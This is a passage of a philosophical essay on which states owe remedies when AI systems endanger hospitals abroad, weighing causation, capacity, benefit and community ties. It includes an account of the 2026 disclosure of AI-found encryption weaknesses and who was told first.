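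Stemplowska (2019), in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, reports that Miller also recognises a humanitarian obligation to do more, but one that nobody may enforce. Stemplowska thinks this is too weak when people are in dire need. Suppose ten children are drowning and ten adults are by the lake, so each adult's share is one child. If one adult saves all ten, the other nine have no one left to save. An adult's duty can therefore shrink when someone else does more, and it is hard to see why it can't also grow when someone else does less.

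We accept that one person's wrongdoing can create duties for others. Nobody thinks that we may ignore orphans because a murderer rather than a flood killed their parents. But Stemplowska doesn't claim that we must always do what others have failed to do. If some lecturers fail to mark their share of the exams, their colleagues may not have to mark those exams, because nobody's life is at stake.

In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) agrees that rescuing more than your share is unfair to you but blames the people who refused to help. They wrong both those they fail to rescue and whoever has to take over. Finley is inclined to agree with the philosopher Anja Karnein that this unfairness doesn't reduce the duty to help, though it can increase the compensation that those who refused owe the rescuer. This seems right about the hospitals, because the patients didn't cause the quarrel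 between the two governments and the third country can't settle it by letting them die.

Most of these arguments concern groups of bystanders, but the builder state is closer to someone who pushed the children into the lake. This doesn't weaken the children's claim on the other adults, but it gives those adults a much stronger claim against the one who pushed than they would have against a fellow bystander.

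In an emergency, Miller and Stemplowska would probably both favour sending the engineers, because failing hospital wards are close to the disaster that Miller's exception covers. They would disagree more about slower dangers. If the builder stopped paying for yearly security checks and the risk to the hospitals rose a little each year, Miller might let the other states stay within their shares. Stemplowska would look at how badly the patients needed the checks and whether the extra cost was reasonable. Finley leaves open how much extra each state must do, but mentions the philosopher Keith Horton's suggestion that the objection to doing more grows with the amount of slack.

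Other states can't do all of the builder's work. They can secure the networks and replace the computers, but they can't make the company hold back its next unsafe version. They can only put pressure on the builder. Miller thinks states that keep a climate agreement could reasonably make trade deals depend on whether others keep it too. Suppliers of chips could set similar conditions. A state that used such conditions only to weaken a commercial rival would be abusing the argument, so the conditions should name the tests the builder has to pass and end once it passes them.

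Stemplowska imagines a state, Slacker, that refuses to take in refugees and forces another state, Fair, to take them, although Fair has already done its share. Stemplowska concludes, more surprisingly, that Fair must not resist if the refugees would otherwise get no protection. Slacker still wrongs Fair twice, by failing to do its own share and by using force, and owes Fair compensation for both. On this view, the builder state could refuse to repair the wards and still be permitted to force the third country to repair them. Governments could easily misuse such a permission, since a state that wanted to avoid its duty could present its threats as concern for the patients.

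### Helping first and recovering the cost later

A capable state can help now and claim the money afterwards, so it doesn't have to choose between the patients and its own fair treatment. Suppose the third country spends $300 million on the wards, and its fair share would have been $40 million. It can then claim $260 million from the builder, plus compensation for advancing the money. If the third country could not afford to wait for repayment, richer states should lend it the sum.

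The rescue changes what the builder owes and to whom. Stemplowska notes that when one adult saves all ten children, the others have no one left to rescue, and any compensation for the effort would go to the rescuer, not the children. Likewise, the builder no longer owes the patients working wards but owes the third country for the repairs. It still owes the patients and their families for injuries and deaths that the engineers came too late to prevent.

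Two states that refuse to help may each try to blame the other. Finley imagines six drowning children and three swimmers, who can each save two easily and three at most. I save three, while Smith and Jones do nothing and the other three children drown. Smith says he added nothing to my burden, because if he alone had joined in, we would each have saved three and I would have worked just as hard. Jones can say the same. Finley replies with Alvin Goldman's idea that everyone who votes for the winner contributes to the victory, even if no single vote decided it. So, on this view, Smith and Jones each contributed to my extra work, and I can complain to both.

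It is harder to get someone to pay than to show that they owe the money. Finley describes how a boat carrying about 500 migrants from Libya caught fire and sank near the Italian island of Lampedusa in 2013, killing more than 300. Italy then used its navy to search for boats in trouble and rescued well over 100,000 people in about a year. Because of the cost, it asked the rest of the European Union for help. The EU's border agency replaced the Italian operation with one that critics said concentrated on border control, and thousands of people still died or went missing each year.

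Italy's partners seem to have accepted that they owed it something, but they had not agreed on how much before the rescues began. For AI, states could agree beforehand on who will put up the money, which records the rescuers must keep and how soon the builder must repay them. Without such an agreement, the third country should still send its engineers to the first hospitals affected. But after several unpaid bills, its government may struggle to persuade taxpayers to keep a team ready.

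## Does profiting from AI create a debt to those it endangers?

Suppose the builder state never repays the third country for restarting the wards. The fourth country in the hospital example didn't build the AI system and has no engineers to send, but it has earned a good income from investing in the company. Under the beneficiary-pays principle, those who gain from a harm or wrong owe something to its victims, even if they did not cause it.

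Philosophers defend three versions of this principle. The first holds that anyone who gains from a wrong can owe something to its victims. The second is narrower and holds that a beneficiary owes something only if keeping the gain prolongs the harm. The third extends the principle to gains from harmful activities for which nobody deserves blame.

### A gain from someone else's wrong

In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, Butt imagines four farmers on a remote island, here called Ann, Ben, Cath and Dora. Each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. Ann works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while the others work five hours a day and grow 200 each. One year, Dora secretly diverts the island's underground river to water her own land, but mistakenly sends the water to Ben's. Ben harvests 400 kilos, while Cath and Dora harvest nothing. Dora kills herself, and Cath will die unless Ann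 or Ben gives her 200 kilos.

Neither Ann nor Ben caused Cath's problem or has any ties to her. Of the four links in Miller's 2001 article, only capacity applies, and on that basis Ann should help Cath because she has the most to spare. But Ann earned her surplus, while Ben's came from water that should have gone to Cath. Butt finds it hard to accept that Ann should be the one to help, and proposes adding benefit to the list of links, as Miller's 2007 book does.

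Butt argues that we can't sincerely condemn a wrong while keeping what we gained from it. Suppose a stranger tampers with my parents' will so that you inherit their house. If you tell me you're sorry but keep the house, your regret is hard to believe, because you could undo much of the wrong and choose not to.

The philosopher Robert Fullinwider objects with an example. While he is on holiday, an enemy of his neighbour switches a construction crew's instructions, and the crew paves Fullinwider's driveway instead of the neighbour's. It seems unfair to make him pay for work he never ordered. Butt replies that the example is persuasive because we imagine Fullinwider paying the full price, say £500. If he would gladly have paid £200 for the new surface, he can give the neighbour £200 and be no worse off than if the crew had never come.

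A beneficiary therefore owes no more than he gained, and usually owes nothing if the wrongdoer pays in full. Butt allows for exceptions when a minor wrong makes a third party very rich and leaves the wrongdoer with nothing. This could easily happen with AI if a company cuts a corner and goes bankrupt after the wards fail, while investors who sold their shares a month earlier keep a fortune.

### When keeping the gain keeps the harm going

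Butt acknowledges in *'A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable'* that defenders of the principle still have to explain which gains create a debt. Barry and Wiens (2014) compare two cases in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*. In one, Bill steals John's car and gives it to Susan, who suspects nothing. In the other, a terrorist's bomb sends Bill and Susan into the same café, where they meet and later start a very profitable business. Susan must give John his car back, but she and Bill seem to owe the bomb's victims nothing special.

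While Susan keeps the car, John is without something he has a claim to, but the bomb's victims have no such claim to the business's profits. Barry and Wiens conclude that innocent beneficiaries owe a remedy only if keeping the gain sustains a wrongful harm. This can happen in two ways. The beneficiaries may hold something the victim has an unmet claim to, or hold its value. Or they may have gained through a practice that wrongs the victim and that nobody has put right.

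Their example of an unjust practice is a law firm whose senior members make it hard for women to get promoted. No particular woman can claim a particular man's job, because nobody knows who would have won a fair contest. But the men who rose through the unfair system owe the women something. If a court makes the firm compensate the women and reform its practices, the men's duty ends, even though they keep their jobs.

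After the wards fail, a company that sells the hospitals new computers at a fair price gains from the failure, but Barry and Wiens would probably say it owes nothing for this. In one of their cases, John needs a car after the theft and buys Susan's own car. She has no duty to him, even though the theft led to the sale.

The fourth country is more like the promoted men. Suppose weak rules let the company endanger foreigners by skipping tests, which raised its profits and the fourth country's dividends. The patients arguably have a claim against such rules, and it stays unmet until somebody compensates them and changes the rules. The fourth country could begin to meet its duty by using its shareholder votes to demand proper tests.

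A government that owns shares in an AI company may reply that it has already spent the dividends on pensions. Barry and Wiens accept that people who innocently build their plans around a gain may owe less of it. But this excuse isn't available to someone who suspected that the gain came from wrongdoing, or to a government that kept its shares after reading warnings about the company's tests.

On this view, the fourth country could have a duty even before the wards fail. Barry and Wiens count violating a person's rights as a wrongful harm, even if the person is no worse off. If the company wronged the patients by exposing them to danger, its investors were already gaining from a wrong.

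### Gains without anyone to blame

If the company and its government took every reasonable precaution, they may have wronged nobody. Climate philosophers face a similar difficulty, because many early emitters didn't know they were doing harm. The political theorist Edward Page still thinks today's rich states should give up a fair share of their gains from the industries that warmed the planet. Otherwise, he argues, they would be condoning the harm linked to their wealth.

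In *Skepticism about Beneficiary Pays*, Barry and Kirby (2017) quote Page and support this conclusion with a story about two villages that fish in the same river. The upstream village has long caught more fish than it needs and stored the rest in snow. Nobody had reason to think the fish could run out, but one year they do, and the downstream village starts to starve. The upstream village should share its stored fish, although it did nothing blameworthy. If it had given the fish to a neighbouring town, that town should share them too.

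The comparison with AI is imperfect because the upstream village has the very fish that the other village needs, whereas the patients never had the AI company's profits. Eggert (2024), in *Compensating beneficiaries*, offers a more suitable argument about actions that harm people but are justified because they prevent something worse. Eggert argues that the people harmed may still have a right to compensation, and that whoever caused the harm need not be the one to pay.

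Suppose the AI system saves thousands of lives in other countries, and careful tests missed the fault that shut down the wards. Releasing the system may have been the right decision, but it still seems unfair for the patients to bear the whole loss. The countries that gained from the system could reasonably share it. This case for payment is weaker than the one against an investor who profits from skipped tests, because the countries have no wrong to correct.

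### Does benefit matter in itself?

The philosopher Thomas Pogge holds that rich countries have a duty not to "contribute to or profit from" the unjust poverty of others. Anwander (2005), in *Contributing and Benefiting*, doubts that profiting matters in the way Pogge supposes. According to Barry and Wiens, Anwander suggests that beneficiaries have a duty only when they owe restitution. On this view, if Susan has John's car, she must return it because it belongs to him, whether or not she enjoyed driving it.

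Barry and Wiens use the law firm as a counterexample, because the men there have nothing that any particular woman could demand back. But they agree with Anwander that a gain alone doesn't create a duty. On their account, the men owe a remedy because keeping the gain contributes to the harm. This makes their principle similar to the contribution principle, though it covers people who had no part in the original wrong.

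*Should the beneficiaries pay?* (Huseby 2015) rejects the beneficiary-pays principle. As Barry and Kirby explain, Huseby accepts that beneficiaries often ought to help but thinks other principles can explain why. One of these is luck egalitarianism, the view that it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through luck alone. On this view, Ben's good luck on the island and Cath's bad luck are reason enough for him to help her.

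If luck alone explains why Ben should help Cath, he has just as much reason to help a farmer whose crop died of disease. A critic can add that it is unfair to ask more of Ben than of an equally lucky farmer whose extra crop left nobody worse off. Defenders have to explain why it matters that Ben's gain and Cath's loss had the same source, a question that *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* examines. Barry and Kirby answer that, in the law firm example, the women would still have a complaint if the men gave their gains to unlucky strangers.

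Four online experiments, each with about 50 Americans, suggest that many people agree. In the first, Walter innocently receives $10,000 as the result of an injustice to John. Hugh is as badly off as John, but because of bad luck. Participants divided the money among the three men, giving John about $4,600 on average and Hugh about $2,400. Sixty-four per cent gave John more than Hugh, while 28% gave some away without favouring John. In the second experiment, Hugh was the victim of a different injustice, and the averages were about $4,900 for John and $2,300 for Hugh.

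In the other two experiments, a stranger had already compensated all the victims in full. John still received the largest average share, about $3,000 each time. But in the third experiment, only half of the participants favoured him over the other victims, and 48% did not. In the fourth, which made clear that the victims no longer minded what had happened, 32% favoured him and 51% did not, although the sample was too small to rule out chance.

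These results count against the claim that people care only about luck. They don't show that people's judgments are right, and the samples were small. The story also said that Walter believed he should give some of the money away, which may have encouraged generosity. A government is in a harder position than Walter because it has to explain such a payment to its taxpayers.

The dispute matters most for states that have no other link to the victims. Heyward (2021) argues that the beneficiary-pays principle is redundant if it only supplements or limits the contribution and ability-to-pay principles, but that it could have a role as an independent one. The builder state already owes the patients a remedy as a contributor, so its profits add little to the case for charging it. The fourth country contributed almost nothing, and if it is not especially rich, benefit may be the only reason to charge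 it more than others.

### Who gains from AI, and from what?

The fourth country has real counterparts. Norway's government pension fund owns small stakes in thousands of companies worldwide, including the largest American technology companies. It earned more than $200 billion in 2024, helped by a rise in technology shares. Chip suppliers have gained even more directly. Nvidia reported more than $200 billion in revenue for the financial year that ended in January 2026, up from about $27 billion three years earlier. TSMC earned more than half of its 2025 revenue from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI.

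These figures don't measure how much anyone gained from the danger AI creates, because most of the money would presumably have come in even if every developer had tested its systems properly. If gains from AI in general created a debt, a company that sold chips only to careful developers would owe as much as one that sold the same number of chips to reckless developers.

| Who gains | From AI in general | From cut safety |
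|---|---|---|
| The builder's home state | Taxes, jobs and influence abroad | A lead that its companies won by skipping tests |
| Chip suppliers | Sales to all developers | Extra orders from developers in a hurry |
| Investors abroad | Dividends and higher share prices | The part of those returns that skipped tests made possible |
| Users abroad | Better or cheaper services | Earlier access and lower prices |
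| Security companies | Tools that make their work easier | Customers who need protection from unsafe systems |

The last row shows that even gains from cutting safety don't always create a debt. Mintz-Woo warns in *Compensation Duties* that if companies had to give up whatever they earned because of climate change, nobody would have a financial reason to sell the goods people need to cope with it. Similarly, hospitals would be worse off if security companies had to hand over their profits. Barry and Wiens can explain why the companies needn't do so, since a company that sells protection at a fair price keeps nothing that the hospitals have a claim to. That explanation wouldn't excuse a security company that lobbied against safety tests to keep its customers frightened.

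Gains are also hard to trace. Mintz-Woo points out that oil profits went to shareholders, many of whom held the shares through large funds without knowing it, and to cleaners and the shopkeepers who served them. Page himself concludes that all existing wealth is to some extent tainted by the activities that cause climate change. If everyone is a beneficiary, the principle no longer helps us choose who should pay. Iwaki calls the difficulty of separating each agent's part in such a system the "disentanglement problem", and suggests that the people involved might agree to set it aside and ask what each of them can do.

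Tracing may be easier for AI, at least at first, because a few companies build the most capable systems and shareholder registers show many of the funds that own them. It is harder to estimate what a company would have earned if it had done the tests. Barry and Kirby describe a similar comparison that Butt uses, between the actual world and one in which everyone dealt with each other justly and by consent. If a month of tests costs $50 million and delays sales worth another $150 million in profit, a company that skips them gains $200 million. An investor with 2% of the shares gains about $4 million, even if its whole stake is worth $400 million.

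This method can also excuse beneficiaries too easily. In an example that Barry and Kirby take from Anwander, some white-owned businesses in South Africa said they would have done better without apartheid. They had still profited from an unjust system, and it seems wrong to excuse them because justice would have made them richer. A state in an AI race could make the same defence, since it might have preferred a world in which nobody raced. Barry and Kirby suggest that people can also count as beneficiaries if a process brings them good things, even if they would have been better off without it.

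### Do the endangered people gain too?

The builder state may answer that its AI also helps the patients. The same system might read their scans and find tumours their doctors would have missed. If these gains outweigh the danger, it is not obvious that anyone owes the patients anything.

In the climate lectures, Miller considers an argument of this kind from the philosopher John Locke. Locke held that people could take unowned land as private property if they left "enough, and as good" for others. By his time, landless English labourers had little left to take. Locke thought this was acceptable because private property had made England so productive that a day labourer there had better food, clothing and housing than a king in the Americas.

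Miller asks whether early emitters of greenhouse gases could use the same defence. Later generations can't burn coal as freely, but they have inherited technologies that industry made possible, including cleaner ways to produce energy. Critics reply that Locke's labourer may be comfortable but has lost the independence that comes with owning land. Developing countries similarly ask for their own share of the atmosphere, which they can exchange for technology if they wish.

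Miller thinks each generation must have enough, but he is not persuaded that each must have the same opportunity to emit. A similar rule for AI would let some gains make up for some loss of safety, but not for a loss that left people below a set minimum. Hospitals that can't rely on their equipment are probably below any reasonable minimum.

The argument that AI's gains offset its dangers works only if the same people receive the gains and bear the dangers. A country's economy may grow because its banks use AI, even as its hospitals become less safe. Sahebi and Formosa (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Global Justice*, would look past national income to what individuals are able to do and be, starting with whether they can live and stay healthy. They argue that poorer countries supply many of the minerals and much of the labour for AI but may miss out on its benefits.

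It also matters whether people accepted the exchange. A hospital that bought the AI system after reading an honest account of its faults has a weaker complaint than one that criminals attacked with an open-weight model it had never used. Fullinwider's point about the driveway also applies here. If it is unfair to charge people for benefits they didn't choose, it is also unfair to reduce what we owe them because of those benefits.

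Death is the hardest case because a patient who dies when the ward fails can't enjoy any later benefit. Before the failure, though, the AI might have made each patient safer overall. Suppose better diagnoses lower a patient's yearly chance of dying by five in 100,000, and possible failures raise it by one in 100,000. The benefit offsets the added risk because the same person gains and loses the same kind of thing, which wouldn't be true if the benefit were cheaper shopping.

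The builder still can't use the better diagnoses to excuse a danger it could have removed without losing them. A surgeon who saves your life may not steal your watch, even though you are much better off than if you had never met. Barry and Wiens similarly argue that Susan would have to return the stolen car even if the theft had led John to a chance meeting that changed his life for the better.

### A gain of 100 and a gain of 5

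Suppose state A builds AI and gains $100 billion a year from it, while state B uses A's systems and gains $5 billion. Each has the same population and faces the same danger, an expected loss of $8 billion a year, not counting deaths. The danger exists only because A's companies skipped tests, which saved them money and let them release their systems earlier. Skipping the tests accounts for $10 billion of A's gain and $0.5 billion of B's.

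| Billions of dollars a year | All gains from AI count | Only gains from cut safety count |
|---|---|---|
| A's gain, the most it could owe | 100 | 10 |
| B's gain | 5 | 0.5 |
| B's expected loss | 8 | 8 |
| A's debt to B (B's loss minus its gain) | 3 | 7.5 |

If only gains from cutting safety count, A's debt to B rises from $3 billion to $7.5 billion, even though the most A could owe falls from $100 billion to $10 billion. The debt rises because $4.5 billion of B's gains no longer count against its claim. This seems right, since B would have had those gains even if A's companies had done the tests.

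A's government would probably prefer to count only A's gains from cutting safety, but all of B's gains. It would then owe $3 billion and could never owe more than $10 billion. This is inconsistent, because if better diagnoses in B's hospitals count against B's claim, A's profits from selling them should count too.

The lower limit matters when more countries are in danger. If four countries were in B's position, A would owe them $12 billion in total when all gains count. When only gains from cutting safety count, their claims come to $30 billion, but A gained only $10 billion that way, so each country would receive $2.5 billion and have $5 billion of its loss uncovered. A would probably owe the rest too, because its companies caused the danger and the contribution principle has no such limit.

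A could also subtract its own expected loss of $8 billion, since it faces the danger too. It would then have gained only $2 billion from skipping the tests, and on Butt's rule it would owe no more than that. But A's government allowed its own people to be endangered, while B's people had no say. A's companies also keep the $10 billion even if A's public suffers the loss, much as businesses could profit from apartheid while it made the country as a whole poorer.

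The limit on what a beneficiary owes matters most for an investor such as the fourth country, which has hardly any other link to the patients. If it owns 2% of A's companies and receives 2% of the gains from cutting safety, it gains $200 million a year and owes at most that much. It owes nothing if A pays in full. If A refuses and the third country has already paid for the repairs, the fourth country still has a debt. Barry and Wiens suggest that when someone else compensates a victim, the beneficiary may owe the money to whoever paid, so the third country could ask the fourth for reimbursement.

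## Do alliances and other ties change who is owed help?

Suppose the third country's engineers are busy elsewhere, and two other countries could restart the wards equally well. Neither built the AI system or profits from it. One is an old ally of the affected country and runs a joint ambulance service with it, while the other has had little to do with it. Most people would expect the ally to send help.

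Miller's community link explains why. People who share a nationality, institutions or a history have reasons to help one another that strangers lack. The link is most useful when nobody is at fault. If a solar storm had shut down the wards, there would be no builder to hold responsible, but the ally would still be the natural country to ask.

Brooks explains the idea with two cases from Miller. When a child goes missing, everyone nearby has some reason to join the search, and we have a further reason if the child is our own.

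### Which ties count?

According to Brooks, Miller thinks a relationship justifies special duties only if it passes three tests. It must be valuable in itself and not merely useful, special duties must be an integral part of it, and honouring those duties must not mean giving outsiders less than they deserve. A white supremacist organisation fails the first test, however loyal its members are to one another.

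Brooks accepts these tests but argues that other groups besides nations can pass them. Catholics in different countries share a faith, run schools together and recognise duties to one another. A profession may pass too. Academic philosophers review one another's work without pay, and often identify more with other philosophers than with the universities that employ them. Brooks is less sure that working for the same company passes, though colleagues of Wael Ghonim, a Google marketing executive, helped to free him after he went missing in Egypt in 2011. Brooks still gives nations some priority, if only because they can act more readily in world affairs.

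If Brooks is right, the affected hospitals could have claims on people whose governments have no ties to the hospitals. A Catholic hospital could ask the Church for help, and its technicians could ask members of their profession abroad. These ties would matter most to a country whose government has few allies.

Military alliances meet Miller's tests less well, because states usually join them for protection and may not value the relationship for itself. But an alliance often includes a promise to help. If a treaty requires its members to send engineers to one another after a cyberattack, each member owes that help because it agreed to give it, whether or not it values the relationship.

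Some apparent ties are really forms of capacity. Engineers who speak the patients' language will probably fix the wards faster, which would be a reason to send them even if the two countries were on bad terms. The alliance itself matters only if we would still choose the ally when the other country's engineers were just as fluent. Collins allows that some or all of the links might reduce to a single one, but still finds it useful to distinguish them.

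### Creating a duty or choosing a helper

An alliance or other tie could give a state a new duty to help, or it could determine which of the states that already have that duty should act on it.

Suppose hospital wards fail in two countries, P and Q, whose patients are equally ill. P has three capable allies and Q has none. If ties create the duty to help, all three states must help P and no state has to help Q. If the three states already owe help because they are able to give it, ties only determine which country each state helps. P's closest ally can help P, and one of the others must help Q.

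For basic help, only the choosing role is defensible, because a patient's claim to a working ventilator can't depend on whether her government has powerful friends. Ties can still create duties to do more than the minimum. Brooks quotes Pogge's view that living together in a political community can increase what people owe one another but can't decrease what they owe foreigners, and finds that Miller agrees. P's ally might therefore owe P new equipment that nobody owes Q, but it may not buy that equipment with money it needs to get Q's wards running.

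Even the choosing role can leave Q unprotected when help is scarce. Suppose there is only one team of engineers. If Q has lost its intensive care units and P only its appointment system, the team should go to Q, because on Miller's view a tie counts only when the needs are similar. But if ten emergencies each struck both countries equally hard, a coin toss would send the team to Q about five times, while a rule that always favoured allies would never do so.

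States that choose whom to help based on their ties should therefore make sure that someone is available to help the countries nobody chooses. They could jointly fund a reserve team that serves unallied states first, and use weak ties to help decide which state leads it. Collins imagines the teenagers who do odd jobs moving furniture, free of charge, for the parents of two of them. The whole group owes the help, but those two should do the heaviest work. Similarly, if several states owe Q a rescue, an old trading partner could take the lead.

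### Who heard about the weak encryption?

A real test came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Banks, hospitals and governments everywhere use encryption to keep their messages secret. The companies had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the American government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They did not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

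The public first heard on 2 December, when the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. The agencies said these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies report that the weaknesses they found don't affect the American standards for it.

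Britain's National Cyber Security Centre issued its own advice the same day. The next day its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). At least one company also knew more than the public. The head of the internet company Cloudflare said, "Yes, we were briefed on something," but added that he could not yet give all the details (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

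| When | Who learned of the weaknesses | How |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2 December, exact date unpublished | The American government | Reports from the two companies |
| By 3 December, exact date unpublished | Britain's NCSC | Classified channels |
| By 3 December, exact date unpublished | Cloudflare | A private briefing |
| 2 December | The public everywhere | American statements that named no broken algorithm |

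By 3 December, Germany's cybersecurity agency was recommending a fast switch to quantum-safe cryptography, according to *BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie* (2026). The American and British announcements don't show whether the agency had been warned earlier. We therefore know that one close ally was warned privately, but not whether every ally was, or whether every state outside the alliance had to wait.

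### May allies hear first?

The companies did not create the weaknesses, which they point out have always existed in the underlying mathematics. The American government's duty to warn others comes mainly from knowing about a danger that others can't see. But it may also have a tie to the people who rely on the encryption, because its standards agency, NIST, approved P-256, an encryption method that much of the internet uses. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a reliable source that P-256 was broken, though no government has confirmed this. A state that sets standards for the world has an institutional link to everyone who trusts them, including people in countries it dislikes.

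The best argument for telling allies first is that a leak becomes more likely as more governments are told. Suppose each government that learns how the attack works has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then about 10% if five governments know and about 98% if 190 do. After a leak, criminals might attack hospitals everywhere.

This argument favours governments that can keep a secret, so it would include a neutral country with a careful security agency and exclude a careless ally. It applies much more strongly to the method of attack than to advice on how to stay safe, because a government can give that advice without revealing how the attack works.

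Security advice can reveal a weakness even when it leaves out the details. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes NSA guidance that told operators of sensitive networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that many websites use. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the list that a family of codes including P-256 was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. Countries with good cryptographers can make the same inference, but others, which may need the details more, have only a general warning.

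Waiting does harm even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. An ally with two months' notice could protect its most sensitive messages during that time, while a country outside the alliance would keep sending messages that a spy could store. Upgrading its encryption later would not protect the messages already stored.

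Outsiders also have to guess how quickly to act. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. The NCSC, which also knows about the discovery, has kept its end-of-2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. Whitehouse adds that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. A health ministry with old computers and no classified briefing can't tell which timetable would be safe for its hospitals.

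A state that learns of the weaknesses before they are made public may also want to exploit them. Whitehouse doesn't expect criminals to do so, and thinks the threat will remain "the domain of national security". For a country outside the alliance, that threat could include the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can tell whether the agency knew about the weaknesses before the companies found them. An alliance may justify warning an ally first, but not delaying everyone else's warning in order to read their messages.

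American officials have differed in whose interests they mention. The three agencies wrote that industry and government should upgrade their systems "with the interests of the American people front of mind". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as wanting AI companies to act in the best interest of "the American people and the world". Under Pogge's principle, a government may give its own citizens extra protection only after it has given foreigners the warning they are due.

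Soghoian also cites a Reuters report that the NSA has shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including a "first look" at findings. A first look could be reasonable if it lasted for a fixed period, long enough to prepare advice everyone could use. Without a time limit, one government could indefinitely control what other countries knew about their own security.

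States outside the alliance are owed a public warning as soon as it can protect more people than it endangers. They are also owed enough detail to know which systems to replace first, and the poorest may need help replacing them. Rival states are a harder case because their spies might use a full explanation against other countries. But their hospitals rely on the same encryption, and public advice to replace it protects patients without showing spies how to break it.

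Cryptographers, like governments, may have a duty to share what they know. Brooks's argument about professions seems to fit them, since they work across borders and test one another's codes. As Soghoian understands it, those who know of the weaknesses have sworn to keep them secret and risk losing access to further information if they speak. Their ties to colleagues abroad give them a reason to press for disclosure, though not necessarily to break their promise and publish an attack.

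### Does a common danger make everyone a community?

People everywhere rely on the same encryption, so a threat to it might itself tie them together. Climbers on one rope have a reason to look after one another even if they met that morning. If AI endangers all of humanity, perhaps every state is in the climbers' position, and the community link extends to everyone.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers some support for this idea. As Brooks describes it, Nussbaum pictures our identities as concentric circles, with the self at the centre, then family, neighbours, nation and finally all of humanity. She argues that we should try to draw the circles closer together. Nussbaum admits that common humanity may "have a hard time gripping the imagination". A shared danger might do so more easily.

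But being in danger together doesn't pass Miller's tests. The members of a community recognise one another as members and value belonging to it. Two strangers in the path of the same avalanche may not know of each other, and neither values being there. The climbers differ because they chose to rope up and rely on one another.

Basing duties on shared danger would also assign them wrongly. Suppose a rich country finishes replacing its encryption in 2027 while its poorer neighbours are still using the old kind. It would no longer share their danger, so its tie to them would disappear just when it had engineers to spare. And if an AI failure threatened only one country's hospitals, no other country would have this tie to the patients.

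A tie to everyone also does little to single out a helper. If all states belong to the same community, membership gives each of them the same reason to act, and each may wait for another to do so, like the six passers-by. We would still have to choose between them on grounds of capacity or causation.

A common danger can lead states to form a community, for example by setting up an institution that sends every member the same warning on the same day. Members could then hold one another to its rules. But their tie would come from the institution rather than the danger, so any duty to protect states that had not joined would need some other ground.

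## What if the grounds point to different states?

In the hospital case, causation points to the builder, capacity to the third country, benefit to the fourth and community to the old ally. These governments can all agree that the patients deserve help and still argue that another state should help first. To settle the argument, states could judge each case as it comes, rank the grounds in a fixed order, decide in two steps, or give each ground a numerical weight.

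### Which duty are they arguing about?

Some of the conflict disappears once we specify what has to be done. Collins imagines that Myanmar brutally oppresses its Rohingya minority, and that generations later the oppressors are dead but Myanmar's relationship with the Rohingya is still badly damaged. Suppose Australia now has the greatest capacity to help the Rohingya, Bangladesh has the closest ties to them, and China gained most from the injustice. Myanmar comes first on none of these grounds, yet it seems wrong to release it from responsibility.

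Collins replies that Myanmar has all three links to some degree, and together they may outweigh another state's single strong link. But Australia's capacity could be large enough to outweigh all three, so Collins adds that the two states owe different things. Australia may have the strongest duty to help the Rohingya in general, but it can't restore trust between them and Myanmar on Myanmar's behalf.

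Similarly, the builder's duty to withdraw the system that shut down the wards doesn't conflict with the third country's duty to send engineers. The conflict is mostly over who should pay, since any state can supply money.

### Four invented states

Suppose repairs and better security for the hospitals cost $10 billion, and four states might pay. The figures below are invented.

| Share of the total (%) | Causation | Capacity | Benefit |
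|---|---|---|---|
| A, the leading developer | 60 | 45 | 50 |
| B, the second developer | 30 | 25 | 20 |
| C, a chip supplier | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| D, a rich state that develops no AI | 0 | 25 | 15 |

The table leaves out ties, which help to decide who should assist whom but are a poor guide to how much each state should pay.

On Miller's approach, a panel would look at the whole table and use its judgement. It would surely give A the largest share, since A leads in every column. D would be harder, because it caused nothing but is as capable as B. The panel might stress D's capacity after a sudden emergency but ignore it after clear negligence by A. Miller would see this flexibility as a strength, because the links that matter most on a mountain also change with the injury. But D can't budget for a duty whose size it learns only afterwards, and it has no calculation to check if it dislikes the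 panel's decision.

### Ranking the grounds

A fixed order is more predictable. If causation comes first, A pays $6 billion, B pays $3 billion, C pays $1 billion, and D pays nothing unless another state can't cover its share. Mintz-Woo describes the ability-to-pay principle as a "backstop" for costs that the polluter and beneficiary principles fail to cover. If A could afford only $4 billion of its $6 billion, the other three would divide the missing $2 billion according to capacity, and D would owe about $0.9 billion.

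Even then, D has an objection, which Mintz-Woo reports from the climate debate. If D has to help because it is rich, perhaps it should spend the money wherever it does the most good, which may be on cheap medicines for the poor. This objection has some force against funding a yearly programme of security checks, but much less against paying for repairs when patients will die this week without them.

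Ranking the grounds also means that a small difference can change who pays first. A poor country that contributed 1% of the danger would have to pay before D, which is far richer but contributed nothing. Some climate theorists avoid this by requiring a state to meet several conditions before it owes anything. Mintz-Woo warns that stricter conditions may leave too few states to cover the cost. For example, if a state had to hold at least 10% of each column in the table, only A and B would pay. C would be exempt because of its low capacity, and D because it caused nothing.

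### Brooks's two tiers

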